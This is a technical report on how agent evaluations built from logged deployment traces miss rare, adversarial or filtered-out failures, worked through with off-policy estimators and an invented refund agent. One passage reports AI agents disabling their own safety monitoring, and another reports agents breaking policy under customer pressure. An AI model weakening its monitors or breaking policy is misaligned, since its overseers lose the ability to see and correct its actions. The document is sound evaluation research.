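# Blind spots in agent evaluations built from logged deployment traces

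## What a deployment trace is and what an evaluation asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's order database. Companies that run agents for real users usually store a record of each session, called a deployment trace. Developers build test sets from these traces, compute failure rates from them, and cite those rates when they argue that an agent is safe to release. Such evaluations have blind spots, which are failures that the stored sessions could not have shown, or could have shown only by luck. A failure may be too rare to have happened yet, may require an attacker who has not yet appeared, or may be something that only a newer agent would do.

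Developers still have three good reasons to want field data. First, invented test tasks tend to differ from what people ask for. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 coding-agent traces from June and July 2026 and found that the requests covered a broader mix of work than SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues that concentrates on programming and bug fixing. Second, field data is plentiful. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting a hand-built suite with 20 to 50 tasks, while *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) had about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations available. Third, a model rarely mistakes a real conversation for a test, but it recognises most hand-built tests and may behave differently as a result.

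### The record of one session

An invented shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, check a customer's identity and pay refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the $38 back. The agent calls the order-lookup tool with the order number, and the tool returns the price, the delivery date and the name on the account. The agent calls the refund tool for $38 without first calling the identity check. The refund tool returns a confirmation number, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

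A full trace of this session holds, in order, the shop's instructions to the model, the customer's message, everything the model wrote, each tool call with its arguments, and each tool result. Labels may be added later, for example when a reviewer marks the missing identity check or the real account holder complains three weeks afterwards that someone else got the money. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* describes a routine way to add them, in which the developer opens a stored trace, writes a grader and runs it. For a refund agent much like the kettle shop's, Anthropic sketches one grader that requires a call to the identity check and caps the refund at 100, another that checks the database to see whether the refund went through, and a language model that scores the agent's manner. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*,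 want the grader's rubric and verdict stored too, since a bad grader can give a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear.

Real traces often record less than the kettle trace. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logging, has draft conventions for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* allows a record to include the agent's version, a conversation identifier, the model's name, token counts and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Messages are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing them by default because they are sensitive and bulky. It also makes the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in. With those defaults, the kettle trace would show that the refund tool ran, but not the amount or the order number. The agent conventions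 also have no field for the probability with which the agent picked its action, a number that many statistical methods for reusing logs need.

Even a complete trace covers only what the agent accessed. Shi and colleagues found that their traces contained tool observations but no full snapshot of the user's files, so they had to reconstruct the missing parts, some by inference. The kettle trace includes the order record because the agent opened it, but not the customer's refund history, which the agent never looked up. The agent's closing message doesn't establish what happened either. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

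### Deployed agent, candidate agent

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. The rule may be random, so the agent can run an identity check for a request one time and skip it for the same request the next. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done up to that point.

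The policy belongs to the whole system, because the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls also shapes what the agent does. A new prompt therefore makes a new policy even when the model stays the same. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of a card-support agent at the digital bank Nubank. All five ran on GPT-5.2, but they count as separate agents for evaluation because their prompts, tool-use rules and architecture differed.

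The deployed agent is the one that produced the logged sessions. The candidate agent is the one under evaluation, usually the next version. Statisticians call the deployed agent's policy the behaviour policy and the candidate's policy the target policy. Off-policy evaluation uses data from the deployed agent to estimate how the candidate would perform. *OTROPE* (2026) extends this definition to language models by treating a model as a policy that maps prompts and contexts to responses.

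An evaluation built from logged traces can estimate a candidate's performance without deploying it to customers. The obvious alternative is a live A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and the rest get the old one. Nubank runs such tests, but Alcobaça and colleagues note that these tests expose customers to the new version's mistakes, so the bank first screens candidates against simulated customers.

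### Four questions

Someone with a log and a candidate agent can ask at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing:

- How did the deployed agent behave?
- How would the candidate have behaved on the same requests?
- How will the candidate behave on next month's requests?
- How will the candidate behave when someone attacks it?

A log most directly records past behaviour, so a good log can support a claim such as "the agent paid out wrongly in one session in 20,000". The same figure is weaker evidence for releasing the next version, because the log doesn't record how that version behaves.

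People in advertising have long asked how a different system would have handled the same requests. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked how the engine that places ads beside Bing search results would have performed during the data-collection period if some part of it had been different. The users, queries and dates stay the same. They treat what the answer guarantees about future performance as a separate problem.

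It is separate because requests change over time. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (2020) formalizes the case in which logged requests follow one distribution, future requests follow another, and the evaluator has a sample of the future requests with no actions or outcomes attached. The change can be large. Williams and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in various ways, and found that the median variation within a single model's life was greater than the median variation between a model and its successor. Some of that variation may come from changes the company made to its system prompts rather than from the requests. Still, a developer who compares the old agent's misbehavior rate in March with the new agent's in April could easily attribute to the agent a difference that came from the requests.

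Attacks are different again, because an attacker searches for requests that make this particular agent fail. Ordinary scores are a poor guide to whether that search will succeed. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and picked out 13 tasks where the customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar reliability scores on the benchmark, measured as the share of tasks an agent gets right on all five attempts. Yet GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break policy under pressure. The simulated customers also followed prewritten instructions, which a real fraudster would not do. OpenAI describes its log-based forecasts in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and keeps adversarial testing alongside them for this kind of risk.

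### Five parts of a trace's probability

The four questions come apart more cleanly in symbols. Let $x$ stand for the opening request together with the person who sends it, $a_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ for whatever comes back. The probability that a session $\tau$ of $T$ steps takes place, stays in the dataset and receives the grade $y$ is

$$
P(\tau,\text{kept},y)=\underbrace{P(x)}_{\text{request}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{agent}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}}\;\underbrace{P(\text{kept}\mid\tau)}_{\text{keeping}}\;\underbrace{P(y\mid\tau)}_{\text{grading}}
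$$

Liu and colleagues use a product of request, agent and environment parts that explicitly includes the environment's hidden state. This report adds parts for keeping and grading, because a real log is filtered and graded before anyone computes a rate from it.

In the kettle session, the request part is the chance that this person writes in with this complaint. The agent part is the chance that the agent looks up the order, times the chance that it then pays without a check, times the chance that it sends the closing message. The environment part covers the tool results and anything the customer writes after the opening message, since the agent receives both in response to its actions.

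Small technical limits can determine which sessions are kept. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with file attachments because their pipeline could not process them. The same rule would exclude every customer who attached a photo of the broken kettle from the shop's data. Grading can affect a result just as much. On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average reliability score of the same 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Field data is harder to grade in one respect, because real sessions come without an answer key.

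The table sets each question against the conditions that produced the log.

| Question | Request | Agent | Environment | Keeping | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed agent, past sessions | same | same | same | same | same |
| Candidate, same requests | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Candidate, next month | changes | changes | may change | may change | same, if nobody edits the grader |
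| Candidate, under attack | attacker chooses it to suit the agent | changes | attacker may control part of it | attacker may evade it | attacker may fool it |

"Same" in the environment column means that the same rule links actions to responses for both agents. The responses will differ once the candidate does something else. For example, if it calls the identity check, it gets back a result that the kettle trace does not contain. Because both agents share the rule, it cancels when we divide the candidate's probability of a trace by the deployed agent's. This leaves the ratio of their action probabilities, which is the importance weight.

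The two parts in the keeping and grading columns can distort an answer even if they don't change. All four questions are about every session and what truly happened in it, but the log contains only the sessions that passed the filters, with a grader's judgment of each. The same rules can also affect a new agent differently. A filter that keeps only sessions with a customer rating will keep a different selection if the candidate annoys different customers, and a grader tuned on the old agent's mistakes may miss a new kind.

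### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the shop has logged 100,000 sessions. In each one, a customer requests a refund and the agent makes one choice that matters, which is whether to check the customer's identity before paying. The deployed agent pays without checking in 0.1% of sessions. The candidate would do so in 10%. For simplicity, both agents choose at random with these probabilities, regardless of the request, which makes estimation easier than it would be with real agents. Of the refunds paid without a check, 5% cause harm because the money goes to someone other than the account holder. Refunds paid after a check cause no harm. The shop keeps every session, and its graders make no mistakes.

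| Expected over 100,000 sessions | Deployed agent | Candidate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds without an identity check | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful refunds | 5 | 500 |
| Harm per session | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |

The log gives the deployed column directly, apart from chance variation. A manager who used the log's harm rate as a forecast for the candidate would be wrong by a factor of 100, even if every record in the log were accurate. Only the agent part has changed. To get from 5 to 500, the manager needs the 5% and both agents' probabilities of skipping the check. The log's evidence for the 5% is about five bad refunds out of a hundred.

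The 5% may not hold next month, because it depends on who is asking for refunds. If a data leak doubled the share of impostors among the shop's customers, it would rise to 10%, and the candidate's expected toll would go from 500 to 1,000 with no change to its policy. An attacker who discovers that the candidate skips the check one time in ten will deliberately request other people's refunds. The 5% would no longer apply, because nearly every unchecked refund the attacker receives is harmful and the attacker chooses how many attempts to make.

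## Which cases never reach the log or the test set

Unlike the shop in the refund example, real companies don't keep every session, and even a complete log covers only the requests that people chose to send to the agent. Developers then discard most of the log when they turn it into a test set. They usually have good reasons, but their filters tend to remove the cases in which an agent could do the most damage.

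### Requests that nobody sends

Suppose one of the shop's customers distrusts chatbots and always phones. The agent's log doesn't contain her requests, so the failure rate calculated from it doesn't cover them. This does no harm until the shop closes the phone line. The agent then has to serve everyone who had been avoiding it, and the shop has no record of how well it handles their requests.

Another customer did try the agent. He wanted to return a gift without a receipt, which the shop's rules allow. The agent refused, and he never used it again. The log contains that one refusal but none of the requests he would have made later.

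Privacy choices remove more sessions. Shi and colleagues used data only from people who had agreed to research use, and OpenAI also excluded some data from its sample of ChatGPT traffic. A developer working on a hospital's patient records has more reason to refuse than one building a personal website, and an agent's mistake with those records could do more harm. It is hard to find out how much the missing sessions differ from the logged ones, because checking would require the data that people withheld.

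Attackers are mostly absent from a new product's log because they have had little time to study the product. A company also can't assume its monitoring works. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Outcomes that a filter prevents

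Sometimes the log contains the request and the agent's action but can't contain the outcome. Suppose the shop puts a fraud filter between the agent and the refund tool. The agent tries to refund $400 without an identity check, and the filter blocks the refund. Nobody learns whether the customer was the real account holder, because no money moved.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would offend before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the evaluation data as coming from the same decision system that people want to improve.

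The size of the gap is easy to work out. Let $b$ be the share of attempted actions that the filter blocks, $h_{\text{paid}}$ the harm rate among those that went through, and $h_{\text{blocked}}$ the harm rate that the blocked ones would have had. The harm rate of all attempts is

$$
h=(1-b)\,h_{\text{paid}}+b\,h_{\text{blocked}}
$$

The log gives $b$ and $h_{\text{paid}}$ but no information about $h_{\text{blocked}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So without further assumptions, we know only that $h$ lies between $(1-b)\,h_{\text{paid}}$ and $(1-b)\,h_{\text{paid}}+b$.

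In the refund example, 100 refunds went out without an identity check and 5 of them were harmful. Suppose the agent had attempted 140 such refunds and the filter had stopped 40. Then between 5 and 45 of the 140 attempts were harmful, or 3.6% to 32%, depending on how many of the stopped refunds were harmful. If the shop removed the filter and a candidate agent paid 10,000 similar refunds unchecked, about 360 to 3,200 of them could be harmful.

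The shop can accept that uncertainty as long as the filter stays and works equally well on the candidate's refunds. But if someone proposes loosening the filter because honest customers complain, the shop needs to know how many of the 40 were honest. It could find out by letting a random share of blocked refunds through, though this would allow some fraud.

An analyst can also go wrong by treating the outcomes of blocked cases as known. Counting every block as a prevented fraud makes the filter look perfect. If the analyst drops the blocked sessions instead, the agent may look safer than it is, because the filter presumably targeted its riskiest refunds.

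### Requests that change because of the agent

The customer who gave up on returning his gift is an example of a wider pattern that Perdomo and colleagues (2020) described mathematically and called performative prediction. According to the summary in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), predictions that inform decisions change the distribution they are meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a predictive model as a causal intervention on the people it makes predictions about.

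Write $\theta$ for the system in use, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arise once people know and use it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a case $z$. The performative risk is the system's average loss on the cases that its own release brings about:

$$
\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]
$$

A system is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the cases that the system itself brings about. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest log until they find nothing left to improve has a stable system, but not necessarily a good one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on the data it induces and still have the highest possible performative risk.

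The shop's agent can end up in much the same position. Suppose that in its first month it receives 1,000 requests. It wrongly refuses all 200 that concern gifts without receipts and handles 760 of the other 800 correctly, for a success rate of 76%. Customers hear about the refusals, and six months later only 20 people a month ask about gifts without receipts, while the other 800 requests still arrive. The success rate is now 760 out of 820, or 93%, although the agent has not changed. Fixing the fault would have added 20 points to the score in the first month but would now add only about two, so the developers have little reason to do it.

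Now the shop releases a version that accepts returns without receipts. The customers who gave up come back, and people who never bought anything also show up because they have heard that the agent no longer asks for proof. In the formula for a trace's probability, the request probability $P(x)$ was the same for the deployed agent and the candidate. Here it depends on the agent, so it should be written $P_\pi(x)$. It no longer cancels when we compare the two agents, and the old log contains no information about its value under the candidate.

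*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticises research in this field for seeking equilibria, and recommends continuous engagement with the affected institutions instead. For a test set built from logs, the nearest practical equivalent is to rebuild it often. Rebuilding captures the requests a new agent has already attracted, so it helps only after the agent's release.

### Tests built from merged code

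A logged session can become a test only if someone can grade a new agent's attempt at the same task. For coding agents, the usual solution is to start from code that people accepted. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with conversations between its developers and one of its coding assistants.

1. **Pair each conversation with a code change.** The assistant logs when a developer accepts its code and keeps it in the final version. REAP uses this to find the change that resulted from the conversation, and requires that the change passed approval and entered Meta's codebase. It drops changes that grew out of several conversations, because no single request then explains the result.
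2. **Keep only single-prompt conversations.** The developer wrote one message and the agent produced the code without further guidance. Jha and colleagues chose this limit for their case study; longer conversations would need a different task classifier.
3. **Remove unsuitable prompts.** Some prompts cite the finished change by number, so an agent could look up the solution. A language model sorts prompts into 17 types of task and rejects those that tests can't grade, such as documentation and questions about code. Automated template messages go as well.
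4. **Undo the change.** Meta's search and build tools follow the current codebase and can't return to an old one. REAP therefore removes the one change from today's code, and drops the task if later edits conflict with the removal.
5. **Find tests that need the change.** A build service proposes tests, and a second model keeps those that depend on the changed code. REAP runs each test three times with the change removed and keeps it only if the third run fails. The first two runs are warm-ups, since tests often fail at first for reasons to do with the machines.

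Harvest is a benchmark of 132 tasks drawn from tens of thousands of code changes. Jha and colleagues ran five models on it three times each. Solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The top three models were within about one percentage point of each other, less than the variation between runs.

The first step selects tasks by the deployed agent's success. If $P(x)$ is the share of requests of type $x$, the share in the test set is

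$$
P(x\mid \text{merged})=\frac{P(x)\,P(\text{merged}\mid x)}{P(\text{merged})}
$$

In the test set, each type of request counts in proportion to how often the old agent and its user completed it, so a type that always failed is missing.

Suppose developers send 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones. The deployed agent succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, and every success gets merged, so the test set has 540 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. A candidate agent does equally well on the easy tasks but solves half of the hard ones.

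| Expected solve rate | All 1,000 requests | The 580 merged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed agent, run again | 58% | 84% |
| Candidate agent | 74% | 87% |

A real gain of 16 points shrinks to less than 3 on such a test set. The set is useful for catching a candidate that breaks what used to work, but it is bad at showing that a candidate can do something new.

Harvest's solve rates are well below those in the right-hand column, but they could be low even if the selection is strong. A merged change can include the developer's own edits, and the test environment lacks the uncommitted files the developer had at the time. Either could make a task hard for an agent even though the original session ended well.

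The consequences for safety are worse. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, and the developer restores it from a backup and writes the code by hand, no agent-written change gets merged, so the session can't become a test. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline drops unmerged work and ambiguous requests, and they expect the remaining tasks to be cleaner than real traffic. Ambiguous requests require an agent to choose between asking and guessing, and a wrong guess by an agent with write access can do serious damage.

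Some other losses shrink the benchmark without obviously favouring any agent. Human reviewers checked 50 prompts that the classifier had rejected as untestable and judged 10 testable. Half of those 10 were requests, such as adding log messages, that the classifier had mistaken for investigations.

### Tasks that someone can rebuild

A test needs merged code only if its grading depends on that code. Shi and colleagues' Trace2Eval pipeline uses a language model to grade the candidate's output against a rubric, so it can use sessions in which the original agent failed. It still has to discard sessions for other reasons.

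Of about 20,000 sessions, 14,603 involved code. Shi and colleagues labelled these by type of task, setting, technical field and the user's role, with both a broad and a narrow label for two of the four. They then chose 300 sessions whose mix of labels resembled that of the full set. Each category got a quota of 300 times its share of the traffic, and an algorithm repeatedly picked the session that filled the largest shortfalls.

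The 300 candidates closely matched the coding traffic across the six labels. Shi and colleagues measured the match by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in category shares, so 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap. The candidates were between 0.006 and 0.023 from the coding traffic, while a pool of three SWE-bench variants was between 0.23 and 0.79 away. But none of the labels records what the agent had access to, such as a live database. The distances also describe the candidates before the last step, which removed more than half of them.

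In that step, a language model voted five times on each candidate, and people decided the close cases. The rules exclude trivial edits because they don't separate good agents from bad ones, and duplicates because they add nothing new. They also exclude tasks that depend on private files nobody can reconstruct, services that require a login, remote systems or internal platforms, because the test environment can't reproduce them. The selection also took the mix of labels into account, and 129 tasks remained.

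Even for these tasks, the pipeline has to rebuild the user's files. One AI agent restores the files whose contents appear in the trace. Others write plausible replacements for missing parts and download public datasets. To check the rebuilt environment, the pipeline repeats the original tool calls in it, and a model scores each new result from 0 to 1 for agreement with the recorded one. The replay score is the mean of these scores. When calls score badly, agents repair the files or the software and try again, usually up to three times.

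Human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces, or 82.6%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 91%. The mean replay score was 0.9175 over 132 sessions. Both results come from calibration samples, not the 129 tasks themselves. A high mean is also possible with serious faults, since a session with 100 tool calls would score 0.92 if eight of them returned completely wrong results.

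The replay score measures whether the environment supports what the old agent did, but a candidate agent may do something else. Files that look irrelevant to the task can remain as empty placeholders, which is fine for judging whether an agent completed the request. But suppose the user's folder held a file of passwords that the old agent left alone. A candidate that went looking for passwords would find an empty file, so the test wouldn't show what it would have done with the real passwords.

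Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made similar exclusions when they built SessionFarmer, described in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. They began with 5,851 public coding sessions and ended with 242 tasks. Along the way they removed tasks that depend on external credentials or on hardware they couldn't reproduce, because they wanted tests that run automatically and give repeatable results. Each environment also has to work with the network switched off.

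A coding agent needs credentials to publish a package, delete a cloud server or post under someone's name. Of the 242 surviving tasks, 79 came from sessions that called for GitHub's command-line tool. The test environment can include the tool, but no task can depend on a working GitHub account. An agent that would push unfinished code to a public repository therefore has little chance to do so during the test.

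SessionFarmer also filters for success twice. It discarded 5,205 of 13,406 recorded snapshots because they had no associated commit, the saved code change from which it builds a task. Later it dropped 34 of 309 tasks because the original code failed the quality standard that candidates would have to meet. The second filter makes sense for a benchmark, because a reference solution should pass its own test and a failure can mean that the standard was too strict. But it also removes sessions in which an agent and a developer together produced bad code and committed it.

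### Conversations with more than one message

REAP is limited to single prompts, so it excludes a large share of ordinary use. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions from software engineers who use JetBrains programming tools. Only 50.9% of the sessions consisted of a single message, and a third had at least three.

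The requests in the JetBrains data also differed from those in benchmarks built from issue reports. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, one such benchmark, but accounted for about 45% of the JetBrains messages. The rest included questions, planning, code review and requests to run commands, and engineers often moved from one kind of request to another within a session. A language model assigned the labels, and three models agreed on about 76% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

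Three public collections of coding sessions also had visibly different mixes, so a test set that is realistic for JetBrains users may be unrealistic for someone else's. The study covered only what users wrote, which protects privacy but means it can't show where agents misbehaved.

Lu and colleagues also found that in 87.6% of their tasks, across the public set and a second one from company records, at least one requirement came after the first message. They kept these requirements by merging the whole conversation into one complete task description, which solves the grading problem but removes the conversation. Of the 226 public tasks labeled for developer pushback, 164 came from sessions in which the developer had pushed back against the agent at least once. Nobody pushes back in the finished test, so it can't measure whether an agent stops when the user tells it to.

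This may not matter much for comparing capability. Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each and ran four models on both versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost, but solve rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. However, the messages were fixed in advance, so none were written in response to what the agent had done.

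### Why the same filter can spare a ranking and spoil a safety estimate

Suppose a filter removes a share $e$ of all sessions. The true rate of any result, good or bad, is

$$
r=(1-e)\,r_{\text{kept}}+e\,r_{\text{removed}}
$$

Suppose the filter removes the 5% of sessions that need a login. An agent solves 50% of the remaining tasks and would solve 40% of the removed ones. Its true solve rate is 49.5%, so the test set's estimate of 50% is close enough. If another agent's solve rate drops by a similar amount when the removed sessions are counted, the ranking doesn't change either.

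If the same agent causes serious harm in 1 of 100,000 sessions without a login and in 1 of 1,000 with one, the true rate is about 6 in 100,000. That is six times the rate the test set would show, even if it were large enough to measure rates this low. Solve rates seldom differ by a factor of 100 between two kinds of task, but harm rates easily can, because in some sessions the agent has nothing to break.

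By this reasoning, the filters affect the two uses quite differently. The judgments in the table are inferences from how the filters work, because none of these projects measured harm in the sessions it removed.

| What the filter removes | Effect on comparing capability | Effect on judging safety |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and trivial edits | Small | Usually small |
| Work that was never merged | Large: hides gains on tasks the old agent failed | Large: removes abandoned and rejected work |
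| Original code of poor quality | Small, with 11% of tasks lost at that step | Large: removes harm that slipped past the developer |
| Logins, remote systems and private files | Small if the agents rank the same way there | Large: removes most ways to affect the outside world |
| Later messages from the user | Small in the JetBrains pilot | Large: removes corrections and orders to stop |

Making a test set more representative doesn't fix the problems in the right-hand column. With 300 places to fill, a kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 sessions has a quota of 0.3, which will often round down to zero. Slinko and colleagues warn that their own method has this problem, because it picks test conversations to match observed frequencies. They give destructive commands and security reviews as examples of rare requests with serious consequences. They advise deciding which of these matter before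 optimising the match, building separate stress tests for them, and reporting those results apart from the main score.

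## Importance weighting and actions the old agent never took

Even a log that kept every session and graded each one correctly would record only the deployed agent's choices. In the refund example, the deployed agent pays without an identity check in 0.1% of sessions, and the candidate would do so in 10%. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each logged refund of this kind 100 times, the ratio of the two rates. The method can work for actions that the deployed agent took occasionally but not for actions it never took, and the usual formulas don't show which case applies.

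### The weighting identity

Consider an agent that makes one decision per session. Write $x$ for the situation, $a$ for the action, and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the session causes harm and 0 otherwise. The deployed agent's policy is $\pi_0$ and the candidate's is $\pi$. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the average harm when an agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The candidate's harm rate is

$$
V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]
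$$

The log contains no actions drawn from $\pi$. But multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$
V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,w\,y\,],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}
$$

The right-hand side is an average over the deployed agent's sessions, with each outcome multiplied by its importance weight $w$. The shop can estimate this average because the log is a sample of those sessions.

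The identity requires three conditions. The shop must know, or have a good estimate of, the propensity $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ of each logged action. The deployed agent must have support for the candidate, meaning that $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, since otherwise the ratio divides by zero. And there must be no confounding. If the deployed agent skipped the check only for customers who seemed trustworthy for some unrecorded reason, its unchecked refunds would be safer than the candidate's, and $\mu$ would differ between the two agents.

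When the conditions hold, the estimates can be very accurate. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the threshold that decides which ads get a prominent place on Bing's result pages, and logged 22 million pages over five weeks. By reweighting those pages, they predicted ads, clicks and revenue per page under a threshold about 18% lower. The predictions closely matched the results from a second, equally large group of pages that used the lower threshold. The uncertainty grew sharply for thresholds outside the range the engine had tried.

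### Estimators and what they trade

Replacing the expectation with an average over the $n$ logged sessions gives the inverse propensity estimator:

$$
\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i
$$

The estimate is unbiased, so its errors would average out to zero if the shop could repeat the logging period many times. But the estimate from any single log can be far off. If the shop had logged only 50 sessions, and one of them included a harmful refund without a check, the estimated harm rate would be 100/50, or 200%.

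Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, propose dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions:

$$
\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}
$$

The weights average 1 in expectation. If the weights in a log average more than that, the log probably contains too many actions that the candidate is more likely to take than the old agent, and the division compensates. In the 50-session log, the other 49 sessions weigh about 0.9 each, so the estimate becomes 69%, which is still very inaccurate but is at least a possible value. The division also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

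There is a better correction for large logs. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study an estimator that subtracts a baseline $\beta$ from each outcome before weighting it and adds $\beta$ back at the end:

$$
\hat V_{\beta}=\beta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\beta)
$$

They show that self-normalising is nearly the same as setting $\beta$ to the candidate's true value, which is usually not the best choice. In large samples, the best $\beta$ gives a mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) at least as low as self-normalising does. They still call self-normalising a convenient default when the log is very small.

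Clipping is a cruder way to reduce variance. In the version that Swaminathan and Joachims describe, the analyst picks a cap $M$ and replaces every weight above it with $M$. Lowering the cap reduces variance but increases bias. This is a poor tradeoff when the outcome is harm, because the largest weights belong to the actions a safety reviewer most needs to know about, those that the candidate takes far more often than the deployed agent did.

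The doubly robust estimator brings in a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the harm from each action. Averaging the model's predictions over the candidate's actions, without any weights, is called the direct method. It has low variance, but it is biased wherever the model is wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the predictions and use the weights only to correct them. For a candidate that acts at random, their estimator is

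$$
\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+w_i\big(y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]
$$

The doubly robust estimator's bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensities, so it is zero if either the model or the propensities are correct. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of unchecked refunds are harmful when the true figure is 5%, and the recorded propensity is 25% too high, which reduces a weight of 100 to 80. If the candidate's true harm rate is 0.50%, the direct method gives 0.30% on average, inverse propensity weighting gives 0.40%, and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.46%.

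Dudík and colleagues also compared the three estimators on nine public classification datasets where they knew the propensities exactly. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than inverse propensity weighting.

### Five harms out of 100,000 sessions

The shop's log of 100,000 sessions should contain about 100 refunds without a check, each with weight $0.1/0.001=100$, and about five of them should be harmful. The other 99,900 sessions have weight $0.9/0.999\approx0.9$ and no harm. The inverse propensity estimate is therefore

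$$
\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{5\times100}{100{,}000}=0.5\%
$$

This matches the candidate's true rate. Because $w\,y$ equals 100 with probability 0.00005 and is otherwise zero, its variance is about $100^2\times0.00005=0.5$. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{0.5/100{,}000}$, or about 0.22%.

| Estimator | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.50% | 0.224% |
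| Self-normalised | 0.50% | 0.223% |
| Best baseline | 0.50% | 0.218% |
| Doubly robust, with a correct model | 0.50% | 0.218% |
| Inverse propensity, weights capped at 10 | 0.05% | 0.022% |

Apart from clipping, the choice of estimator makes little difference here. Random variation in which unchecked refunds go to impostors accounts for 95% of the inverse propensity estimator's variance. Even a perfect model could not remove this variance, because it could predict only that the chance is 5%. Clipping makes the standard error much smaller, but the resulting estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

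Each harmful refund moves the main estimate by 0.1 percentage points. About one log in eight would by chance contain two or fewer such refunds, and the shop would then estimate the candidate's harm rate at 0.2% or less.

### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise a weighted log by its effective sample size:

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}
$$

The effective sample size is $n$, the number of logged sessions, when all sessions have equal weight, and close to 1 when one session has nearly all the weight. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) treats a value far below $n$ as a warning that the estimate depends on only a few records.

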